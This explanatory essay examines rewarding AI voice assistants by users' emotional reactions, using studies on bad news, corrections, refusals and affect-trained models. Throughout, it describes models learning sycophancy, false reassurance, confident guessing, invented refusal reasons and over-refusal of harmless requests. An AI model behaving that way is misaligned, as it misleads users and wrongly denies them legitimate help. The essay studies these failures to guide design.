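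People may react to a message partly based on whether it comes from an AI. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) describes a survey by Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University in which people mildly preferred patient messages written by AI, but were more satisfied when told that the author was human. Some of the displeasure in a user's voice may therefore be about who is speaking, and rewording the message won't fix that.

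There is also some direct evidence that warmer AI replies can be worse. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, notes that higher empathy ratings for AI-written replies to patients sometimes came with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. Most of its evidence on communication with patients comes from evaluations of written output, so it does not show how patients would sound on hearing the replies.

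Comfort and understanding can also improve together. ChristianaCare (2026), an American health system, gave cancer patients an avatar with their own doctor's face and cloned voice to prepare them for a first radiotherapy consultation. Patients who used it reported less stress and a better understanding of their treatment. But the avatar explained a treatment, not a new diagnosis, and it followed a script, so it could do little to calm them by leaving things out.

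### Different ways of telling the same truth

Distress after bad news can be a fair complaint about how the assistant delivered it. An assistant might announce a worrying test result while the user is driving, or read out a missed deadline in a cheerful voice. Tranberg and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors in their study may have deserved their lower ratings because they concentrated on the message and paid less attention to the patient. In *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, a survey of 1,025 emergency patients, careful listening had the strongest link with how compassionate patients found their doctor.

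An assistant can improve how it delivers unwelcome news without changing the message. *Compassion*, a review of healthcare research, includes a randomised video study by Fogarty and colleagues in which a doctor's added expressions of compassion lowered viewers' anxiety without changing their treatment decisions. The added compassion did not help viewers remember more of the information, so calming a listener does not necessarily leave them better informed.

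As a rough model, the voice score after bad news is

v = f + g + e

where *f* is the reaction to the fact, *g* is the reaction to how the assistant told it, and *e* is everything else, from the headache to the classifier's errors. When the policy chooses between a warning and a reassurance, *f* differs between them and can easily outweigh *g*. When it chooses between two versions of the same warning, *f* is the same for both and cancels.

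An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy gives a brusque warning with probability 0.40, a considerate warning with probability 0.40 and the false reassurance with probability 0.20. With more than two replies, the average push on each reply's internal score becomes p × (R − R̄), where *p* is that reply's probability, R is its reward and R̄ is the average reward over all the replies. The last column shows the case without the reassurance, where each warning has a probability of 0.50.

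| Reply | Voice score | Push with all three replies | Push with the two warnings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusque warning | −0.6 | −0.136 | −0.075 |
| Considerate warning | −0.3 | −0.016 | +0.075 |
| False reassurance | +0.5 | +0.152 | not available |

When the assistant can choose the reassurance, training makes both warnings less likely, including the considerate one. When that option is removed, training on the same voice scores makes the assistant favor the considerate warning. A designer can therefore use how users sound to help choose how to tell them the truth, but must decide on other grounds whether to tell them.

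It can be hard to decide whether two versions convey the same truth. The script for the optimistic doctor in the Houston videos added only a vague possibility, not a promise of a cure, and a designer might easily classify that as a gentler tone. A practical test is to play each version to someone who has heard nothing else and ask what the user should now believe or do. If one listener answers "don't take both tonight" and another answers "it's probably fine", the versions differ in content, however similar the wording. For the application, both listeners should be able to say that the deadline has passed, that late applications close on Friday and that they cost £30. Designers also need to test whether a delay would leave the user enough time to act. News of the deadline can wait until a driver has parked, but a warning about medicines has to come before the user takes them.

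An assistant can make unwelcome news easier to hear while staying honest. John and colleagues found that people disliked messengers less when they knew the messengers meant well. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, a summary of the experiments, adds that an apology or an expression of empathy was not enough on its own. An assistant could say that it is mentioning the deadline now because there is still time to apply, which explains its purpose and gives the user something to do. Extra cheerfulness is less reliable, since some of the doctors interviewed for *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* worried that optimism could sound patronising or seem to minimise a patient's distress.

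Even for comparing deliveries, the user's voice can mislead, because people do not always sound upset when they hear terrible news. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (2026) describes a simulated lung cancer patient for training doctors. The experts who tried it wanted later versions to include crying, sudden shock and prolonged silences. A reward computed from the user's next words cannot score a silence, and it may score a stunned "okay" as neutral. A delivery that leaves people too shocked to speak could then outscore one that lets them cry.

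### People who would rather not know

Some people prefer not to know certain things, even after reflection. Someone whose parent had an incurable inherited disease may decide not to take a test for it after years of thought. This preference is consistent with defining reflective interest as what users would endorse after learning the relevant facts, because a person can learn a fact, judge that the years without it were better, and not endorse having been told.

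People differ widely in how much information they want. Tranberg and colleagues cite a study of behaviour that cancer patients considered harmful, in which 65 per cent said that too little information was harmful and 60 per cent said that too much was, so at least a quarter must have thought both. The same patients ranked vague promises among the worst things a doctor could do, yet the patients in Houston responded warmly to the vague doctor. The two groups were different people, but we would expect this contrast if patients object to vagueness in principle and find it comforting in the moment.

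A reward based on how users sound cannot identify the people who would rather not know. People who wanted the truth and people who didn't may sound equally distressed on hearing it, and equally calm if they never hear it. In the Houston trial, Tanco and colleagues asked 100 patients beforehand whether they preferred realistic or optimistic information, and found no significant link between their answers and how compassionate they judged the doctors to be. A trial this small could have missed a modest link, but its results don't support inferring patients' preferences from their reactions.

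The better method is to ask first. SPIKES, a protocol that doctors use for breaking bad news, includes a step for finding out how much the patient wants to know. A voice assistant can do the same, but asking "Do you want to hear something upsetting about your results?" already gives away most of the answer. A user who is waiting for test results should therefore be able to set the preference before the results arrive, and change it later.

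Such a preference should also have limits. A patient may decline to hear how long they are likely to live, but they can hardly make an informed choice about chemotherapy without knowing whether it could cure them. The case for withholding the news is even weaker when the user can prevent the harm or when someone else would bear it. The user with the headache asked directly about a danger they could still avoid, and their irritated "Oh, great" afterwards is not evidence that they would rather not have been told.

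## Corrections and refusals

An affect reward gives a helpful correction and a mistaken one the same low score if the user sounds equally annoyed by both. Suppose a user with flu asks a voice assistant for a reminder to take their antibiotics at eight. The assistant answers that antibiotics don't work against flu, and the user sighs and says, "Just set the reminder." If the tablets are left over from last winter, the correction was right and the user needed it. If a doctor prescribed them that morning for a bacterial chest infection that followed the flu, the correction was wrong and the user has reason to be annoyed.

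Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. An assistant should admit when it can't find out whether two medicines are safe together, and it should decline to help a caller get into someone else's bank account. But assistants also decline questions that they could have answered correctly and safely. Users often sound displeased in all of these cases, and their displeasure shows that they didn't get what they wanted, which the developer could already see from the transcript.

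### Why being contradicted displeases people

A correction can annoy someone even when the fact is harmless. A user who learns that a film came out in 1994 rather than 1996 has lost nothing, but the assistant has just told them they were wrong, perhaps in front of friends. Some of the annoyance may be the misplaced blame that people direct at messengers. Users also judge a correction using the belief it is meant to change. Someone who is sure that antibiotics cure flu will think the assistant's right answer is a mistake until they check or think again, and a reward based on how they sound is assigned before they do either.

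Accepting a correction also takes effort, and research on teaching suggests that people can mistake effort for a sign of poor learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory university physics either to active classes, where they worked on the material themselves, or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups received the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the session, had learned a great deal and wanted all their physics courses taught that way. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment the next semester, with almost 150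 Harvard undergraduates taking part.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the extra mental effort the active classes required, which students at first took as a sign that they were learning badly. They warn that judging teachers by students' impressions could promote worse teaching. An affect reward could likewise make a voice assistant worse at teaching when it helps with homework. A child who hears "not quite, look at the second step again" has more work to do than one who hears the solution, and will probably sound less happy.

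A smooth delivery can make people feel they have learned more from the same lesson when they haven't. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning* describes experiments in which an instructor either lectured with gestures, a lively voice and well-placed pauses, or read from notes in a monotone. People who saw the lively version thought they had learned more, but memory tests showed no difference, either immediately or a day later. Developers also adjust liveliness and pauses in synthetic voices, so an affect reward could make users more confident that they understand without improving their understanding.

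The evidence from classrooms is mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77 per cent of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 per cent in classes with a lot of it. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) found that an interactive session improved both learning and the feeling of learning. They gave 146 second-year medical students a lecture and an interactive session on separate days, in random order. After the interactive session, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. These students had already worked in teams during their first year, so the effort of an interactive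 session may have bothered them less.

Even in that trial, feelings were a poor guide to who had benefited. Students in the upper half of the class, judged by their first-year grades, gained only 0.05 standard deviations on the test, which could easily be chance, while their feeling of learning rose by 0.48. A developer who rewarded the feeling would have chosen the better teaching method, but would have believed it helped students whose scores hardly changed.

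All of these studies used questionnaires about whole classes, and none recorded how a student sounded after a correction. They support the modest conclusion that a learner's immediate impression can be misleading when the better response demands more work. Preparing people may reduce the problem. Deslauriers and colleagues describe a successful attempt to correct students' misperception, and Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that the struggle is a sign of deep learning. A language tutor could explain to learners in the first lesson why it will interrupt them when they make mistakes.

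### Choosing an assistant that agrees

An assistant can avoid displeasing users by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied it in text conversations about personal problems. They built three versions of one language model, all with the same instructions about tone and style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning.

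In one experiment, 500 American adults described a situation they wanted advice on and had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels. They then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

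These choices are only weak evidence of what participants would endorse on reflection. Participants had exchanged three turns with each version and had no chance to act on the advice, so they were reporting another early reaction. Dismissing what they valued would also be wrong, because someone who has had a miserable week may want to feel understood and may still be glad of it a month later.

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 adults to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose to suggest topics where encouragement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep, ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Users of the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations than users of the other two, and found the conversations more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-world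 social interactions, which they rated 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version.

That difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because users compared those people with the AI. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but with the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13, so friends and family may have seemed less special. An affect reward would probably have favoured the sycophantic version, since people felt better after talking to it. The reward would not have reflected their lower satisfaction, which concerned conversations the assistant did not hear.

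### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less likely to correct people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite real chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

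The original models gave wrong answers between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user combined a false belief with an emotion. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap.

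The web page that accompanies *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response", which a frightened caller could easily take as a yes.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused most of the damage. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test. A developer who tested only general ability and refusals could therefore miss the problem.

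The models were trained by imitation, so the experiment does not show what an affect reward would do. Instructing the models to be warm, without training, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The newest of the five models dates from 2024. The results are still a warning to anyone building an affect reward, because warmth is an obvious way to make people sound pleased. The finding about sadness is particularly relevant because a voice assistant can hear sadness that the user never mentions. But the experiment used written statements of emotion and did not test whether a sad tone of voice has the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they had not shown that this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

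### Admitting ignorance

When an assistant doesn't know the answer, it can say so or guess. A guess that sounds plausible but is false is called a hallucination. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing how 599 American adults reacted to correct answers, hallucinations and refusals.

Each participant read answers to 18 general questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink, and rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. Nahar and colleagues had prepared the answers in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but displayed them as if the AI were typing. One group saw nine correct answers and nine hallucinated ones. Two groups saw two refusals and two saw four, with the remaining answers split equally between correct and hallucinated. In every refusal, the AI said it was unable to answer. In half of the groups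 with refusals, it also gave a reason, either that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

| Group | Correct answer | Hallucination | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown |
| Two refusals, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

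In every group that saw both, participants were more satisfied with an invented answer than with an admission of not knowing. They rated the invented answers as less accurate than correct ones, at about 3.1 out of 5 compared with about 3.9. But they learned which answers were false only at the end, so the results do not show that people want answers they know to be wrong. When asked whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none, their average response was close to the middle of the scale.

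The choice of questions may also have made refusals look worse. Every question had a known answer, and some were as simple as what happens if you swallow gum. A person who hears an AI say it can't answer such a simple question may reasonably conclude that it isn't much use. Refusals might score better on plainly hard questions, such as how two rare medicines interact.

When participants saw two refusals, explanations raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be chance. Even with two explained refusals, average satisfaction across all 18 answers was 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 of the group that saw no refusals. Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons by design, without regard to what the models had found, and participants were still more satisfied with refusals that came with a reason. Training on satisfaction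 could therefore teach an assistant to give a reason whether or not it is the true one.

A simple calculation shows how strongly these ratings favour guessing. Suppose a developer used them as the reward, and let *q* be the probability that a guess is correct. With the figures for two explained refusals, the expected reward for guessing is

3.77q + 2.99(1 − q)

This never falls below 2.99, whereas a refusal earns 1.91. The assistant would do better to guess even if it were certain to be wrong. The developer could subtract a penalty *c* from every wrong answer. For refusing to become the better choice whenever *q* is below some threshold *t*, the penalty has to be

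c = 2.99 + (3.77t − 1.91) / (1 − t)

If the assistant should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong, *t* is 0.5 and the penalty is about 2.9 points. For a question about medicines, a developer might set *t* at 0.95, which raises the penalty to about 36 points on a 1-to-5 scale. To apply any such penalty, the developer must know which answers were wrong, and satisfaction ratings don't show that.

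At the end, Nahar and colleagues asked the same participants how competent, trustworthy, useful and likeable the system was as a whole, and found no significant difference between the five groups. A developer who scores every turn would thus find a large penalty for refusing that might not appear in ratings of the whole experience. Refusing also did not lead participants to rate the systems' other answers as more accurate.

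People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones, though they could still do it to some extent. If their voices follow the same pattern as their ratings, the users whose reactions most encourage guessing will be among those who find it hardest to notice a bad guess.

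### Declining for safety

An assistant may also know the answer and decline to give it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes refusals on safety or ethical grounds from simple technical denials, because the former also express a moral judgement. An assistant that lacks knowledge can search for the answer or suggest someone who has it, but more knowledge will not make it right to help with a fraud.

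When an assistant admits ignorance, it protects the user from a bad guess, so the user may come to appreciate the admission. A safety refusal can protect someone else. If the assistant refuses to find a former partner's new address, it protects the former partner, and the user may always resent the refusal. The user's reflective interest therefore cannot be the only standard for safety refusals, because the right response may be one the user would never endorse.

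In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how 480 American participants reacted to safety refusals. Participants rated each reply immediately after reading it, giving 3,840 sets of ratings in total. They played a role, such as someone asking for classic jokes either to compile a light-hearted book or to offend a particular group. The reply complied fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, pointed to a safer topic, or gave general information without the useful details.

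Participants preferred full compliance whichever motive they had been given, and reacted worst to flat refusals. People playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than people playing an innocent role did to a needless one. If real users behave the same way, an affect reward would penalise justified refusals more than needless ones. But these participants were only pretending, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in role. An innocent person who urgently needs an answer may be much angrier at a refusal than someone imagining a joke book.

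Zheng and colleagues found that partial compliance, in which the assistant gives only general information, did less than half as much damage to users' opinions as a flat refusal, and they recommend it for that reason. It suits some requests well, such as a question about how a dangerous reaction works in principle. But they define it as a reply that appears cooperative while being deliberately vague or incomplete, and in which the assistant never says it is refusing, so a user may think they have heard the whole answer. Someone who asks what to do about a double dose of a medicine and gets only pleasant generalities may not realise that they need to call a pharmacist. An open refusal would serve that person better, even though they would like it less.

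### When the user is right to be annoyed

A developer who ignored users' annoyance would miss real faults. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 56.77 per cent of the questions it should have answered. In another test, Qwen2-VL fully refused 23.4 per cent of harmless requests. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Still, much of the irritation with an assistant that behaved like this would be justified, as would irritation with one that wrongly corrected a user about their own prescription.

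How much the annoyance reveals depends on how often people are annoyed by right and wrong responses. Let *w* be the share of corrections that are wrong, *a* the chance that a user sounds annoyed after a wrong correction, and *b* the chance after a right one. The probability that a correction was wrong, given that the user sounds annoyed, is

P(wrong | annoyed) = w·a / [w·a + (1 − w)·b]

Suppose that one correction in ten is wrong, and that users sound annoyed after 80 per cent of wrong corrections and 60 per cent of right ones. When a user sounds annoyed, the probability that the correction was wrong is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for corrections overall. If the developer penalised the assistant whenever a user sounded annoyed, about 87 per cent of the penalties would fall on corrections that were right.

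Annoyance could be an even worse signal for refusals. If half of refusals are needless, and users sound annoyed after 70 per cent of needless refusals and 80 per cent of justified ones, as the role-playing experiment might suggest, then about 47 per cent of the refusals that annoy users are needless. Annoyance would then be slight evidence that a refusal was justified. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. Even so, the calculation assumes a perfect emotion classifier.

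To judge the response, the developer needs evidence about its content and about the user's situation.

| Response | Annoyance is fair if | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The user was right, or the correction didn't apply to them | A reliable source, plus the relevant facts about the user |
| Admission of ignorance | The assistant could have found the answer | A second attempt with more time or a search, checked against a verified answer |
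| Safety refusal | The request was harmless in context | The user's stated purpose, and a reviewer applying a written policy |

The user's next sentence may contain some of this evidence. If the user says "My doctor gave me these this morning," a reviewer has a reason to check. "Just set the reminder" gives no reason, yet it can get the same emotion score. The user may be mistaken or lying, and a stated purpose is especially easy to invent when the request is dangerous. A reviewer should also judge the reply without hearing the user's tone, or the user's annoyance may influence the verdict it is supposed to be checked against.

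The assistant can often get the missing fact before it corrects the user. In the antibiotics example, it could ask whether a doctor prescribed them for this illness. The question might still irritate the user, but it lets the assistant reply correctly whether or not a doctor did. It also leaves a record that a reviewer can use later.

Annoyance can still help a developer decide which conversations to review first. But reviewing only those conversations would miss hallucinations that users found satisfying and false beliefs that the assistant did not correct. For example, the user would probably have thanked the assistant if it had set the reminder for the leftover antibiotics without comment. The developer therefore also needs to review a random sample of conversations in which the user sounded content.

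## What a model learns when it is trained on users' affect

People's ratings and choices suggest which replies an affect reward would favour, but training can also produce replies that nobody thought to test. Several research groups have trained models with such a reward in written chat. Most of them used a second language model to play the user and report an emotion.

### A booking assistant trained on the user's next emotion

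Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Their system, LUSTER, helps people find and book trains, hotels and restaurants. Its language model first learned to imitate human operators in about 8,400 written conversations. It then practised on a simulated user, which generates the next message and one of seven emotion labels, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or abusive.

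At each turn the policy writes six alternative replies to the same message, and the simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. With *x* for the score of one reply, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) taken over the six, the reward is

r = (x − mean) / SD

One of the six replies is then picked at random to continue the conversation. The method cancels out any mood the user already had, and does so more cleanly than a baseline from earlier turns. But it needs a simulator, because a real user hears only one reply.

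Comparing the replies with one another does not remove the effect of users' reactions to bad news. Suppose four of six replies to the medicines question are warnings that score −1, and two are reassurances that score +1. The mean is −0.33 and the standard deviation 0.94, so each warning gets −0.71 and each reassurance +1.41. Scores of −0.1 and +0.1 would give the same result, so shrinking the scores before this step would change nothing. If all six replies are warnings and all six annoy the user, the standard deviation is zero and LUSTER's training discards the case. Training therefore pushes a policy toward the reassurance only if the policy already offers it occasionally.

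Feng and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then repeated the comparison with a Phi model that had done worst before reinforcement learning. They tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. Success means the user got the right information and any booking they needed. Sentiment is the average emotion score per turn. Concept errors are details the system planned to state but left out, or details it stated without any basis.

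| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: concept errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment | Phi: concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| Emotion labels only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Labels and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Labels and success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
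| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

When the Llama model was trained on the sentiment reward alone, its simulated users' sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404, but success fell from 54.4 to 49.0 per cent and concept errors rose from 1.69 to 2.19 per cent. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when its information is invented or incomplete. A made-up departure time, for example, is as pleasant to read as a real one if the user doesn't know it is wrong. The fall in success is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from chance differences between the test conversations, although a second training run might still give a different result.

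The sentiment reward alone raised the Phi model's success from 47.2 to 49.8 per cent, so the harm is not universal. Feng and colleagues think models exploit the reward in different ways. A weaker model may also make more of the obvious mistakes that irritate people, in which case learning to avoid irritating them is useful. Even so, the sentiment reward raised concept errors in both models, compared with versions trained only on emotion labels.

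Combining the sentiment reward with a reward for completing the task gave the Llama model its best success rate, 58.0 per cent, with sentiment at 0.352. This combination seems worth copying, but the success reward probably accounts for most of the improvement. Alone, it brought the success rate to 56.9 per cent, and the further gain from adding the sentiment reward is less than one standard error in either model. With Phi, adding the sentiment reward to the success reward slightly lowered sentiment.

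Feng and colleagues also paid people to do booking tasks in writing with either the full system or a version that had no emotion training and no reinforcement learning. Of those who used the full system, 90.9 per cent said they got everything they needed, and they rated their mood afterwards at 4.22 out of 5. The figures for the simpler version were 87.8 per cent and 4.05. Each system received fewer than 100 ratings, and Feng and colleagues report a significant advantage only over an older system. The comparison also can't show how much of any difference came from affect and how much from the success reward. The sentiment-only version failed more often, but nobody tried it on people, so it is unknown whether real users would have enjoyed it.

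In the logs, the full system asked clarifying questions in 72.7 per cent of conversations, up from 53.1 per cent, and ended warmly in 22.2 per cent, up from 10.2 per cent. Clarifying is usually good practice for a booking assistant, but it can be overdone. When one user had finished and wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked for the day of travel, the departure point and the destination.

The experiment differs considerably from real use of a voice assistant. The simulated user predicted emotions with a macro-F1 of only 0.52 and wrote fuller messages than the paid participants did. Booking a train also rarely involves unwelcome news, so the experiment probably understates what an affect reward would do on hard turns.

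### The evidence in favour of affect

The best case for rewarding affect comes from an older experiment with real people. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges. They then trained new chatbots, each on one signal from those exchanges, such as the sentiment of people's replies, the number of words they typed, their laughter (counted as "ha"s) or their votes for and against messages.

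People chatted with the new chatbots and rated them on five 7-point scales, including quality, fluency and empathy. The chatbot trained on sentiment had the highest total, 15.40 out of 35, compared with 13.57 for the one trained to prolong conversations and 13.00 for the one trained on votes. For casual conversation, learning from how people reacted worked better than learning from what they deliberately marked as good.

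Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of votes. They had told people to use the buttons, but voting was a chore and few bothered, whereas every reply carried some sentiment. The result therefore supports using affect as a plentiful signal, but it doesn't show that a reaction is a better judgment than a vote when both are available.

A follow-up using about 45,000 exchanges, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), weakens the result. Training on sentiment still gave the highest quality score, 2.60 out of 7, but its total score of 14.40 was no better than the 14.53 for training on votes. A simple penalty for repetition scored 15.48, and the original chatbot, without reinforcement learning, scored highest at 16.03. The margins of error are about two points, so none of these differences is reliable. The low quality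 scores also mean that these were poor chatbots, which a signal that merely discouraged nonsense could have improved. A current model seldom produces nonsense, so it has less to gain from such a signal.

The chatbots trained on people's reactions all became more polite, cheerful and supportive. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying how happy it was that the user was not alone. Chatbots trained without any restraint asked a question in every message, because questions earned part of the reward, and made each message as long as the system allowed. Their messages often made no sense.

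Jaques and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that grows as the new policy's choice of words departs from the original model's. Developers still use such penalties, which keep language realistic but protect much less against false reassurance, because "most people have no problem with that" is ordinary English. Even with the penalty, the chatbot that drew the most positive reactions was not the one people rated highest, and Jaques and colleagues conclude that rewards based on such reactions are an imperfect proxy for human judgments of quality.

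### From solving problems to offering comfort

A more recent experiment shows the same drift in a capable model. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to comfort simulated users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulated user updates its emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100, after every reply, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

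The model's score on a benchmark of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of the time. Its score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, and its programming score rose slightly. The emotional support benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the large gain mainly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do. The small changes in mathematics and programming are more informative, because they suggest that an affect reward need not damage a model's general abilities.

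Training changed how the model responds to a problem. Praise and expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), its replies moved from well below zero to +4.08. The little advice it gave was better received than before, which suggests that it had learned when to offer it. This is an improvement for someone who wants comfort after a quarrel. But none of the training topics resembled a question about combining medicines, and the instructions gave the model the goal of improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to them.

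A designer can reduce the pressure to please by changing the target. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, set a realistic goal for each simulated conversation. When a user demands something the model should refuse, the goal is a user who is less frustrated and still willing to talk. With *x* for the user's emotion at the end, progress towards the goal scores

f = (x − start) / (goal − start)

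and the score cannot exceed 1. If anger starts at 75 and the goal is 45, bringing it down to 45 earns full marks and bringing it down to 10 earns no more. A considerate refusal can therefore score as well as giving in. Training on these conversations raised one model's overall score from −22.4 to +22.4.

The formula alone doesn't penalise giving in, however, and giving in may be the easier way to reach the goal. The formula also depends on knowing the kind of conversation. Zhu and colleagues had a language model set the goals beforehand, using the whole scenario. A live assistant would have to work out during the call whether to refuse, and a mistake would set the wrong goal.

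### A soothing voice while the assistant fails

*No Hard Feelings*, a 2026 experiment by Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues, used real voices to measure the signal that an affect reward would use, but did not train a model. The researchers asked 394 people to call a simulated bank about a missing $500 transfer. The assistant ran on Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface. One version acknowledged the caller's emotions and adapted its tone, while the other stayed polite and professional. In half of the conditions, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood the caller before resolving the problem.

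The empathic and plain versions of the assistant did about equally well when nothing went wrong. When the assistant kept failing, callers' satisfaction averaged 4.34 with the empathic version and 3.36 with the plain one, and callers reported less verbal aggression with the empathic version. The anger in their voices rose during conversations with the plain version but stayed flat with the empathic one.

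Efthymiou and colleagues interpret this as empathy protecting people from the frustration that a failure would otherwise cause. That benefits someone who is already worried about $500, and in this experiment the assistant eventually solved the problem. One of the researchers works at Hume AI, whose software supplied the voice and also measured the anger. The satisfaction scores came from a questionnaire, so they don't depend on the software's measurement of anger.

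The same finding suggests that a reward based on vocal anger could miss an assistant's failures, though this is an inference. Both versions misunderstood their callers, but such a reward would have penalised mainly the plain version. Shi and Yu could use sentiment to train a bus information line because annoyance there usually followed a failure, but a soothing voice weakens that link.

Learning to soothe callers could slow the assistant's progress in understanding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caller's voice scores +0.2 when the assistant understands, −0.5 when it misunderstands in a plain voice and 0 when it misunderstands in a soothing one. The gap between success and failure, which drives the learning, is 0.7 with the plain voice and 0.2 with the soothing one. Once the assistant has learned to soothe, training pushes it less than a third as hard to understand people.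 It may learn to soothe first, because a tone of voice is probably easier to change than a difficulty with accents.

A developer can avoid this and still keep the soothing voice. Callers who have been misunderstood usually repeat themselves, even when they are calm, and software can count the repetitions. Penalizing repetitions separately would maintain the incentive to fix the fault.

### Why more training can make it worse

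Training on an affect reward pushes a model towards the replies that score highest. Replies that please users for reasons they would not endorse on reflection can be unusually common among these, even if the reward matches users' reflective interests for most replies. Researchers call the result over-optimisation of a proxy, in which the score keeps rising while the outcome it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

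Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for this. They studied models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any reward. Let π₀ be the policy before training, *r* the reward and β the strength of the training. In the standard idealised case, the trained policy gives each reply *y* the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

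where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trait becomes more common exactly when, among the original policy's replies, it goes together with a high value of exp(β r). If the training is weak, this comes down to whether replies with the trait have a higher average reward than replies without it.

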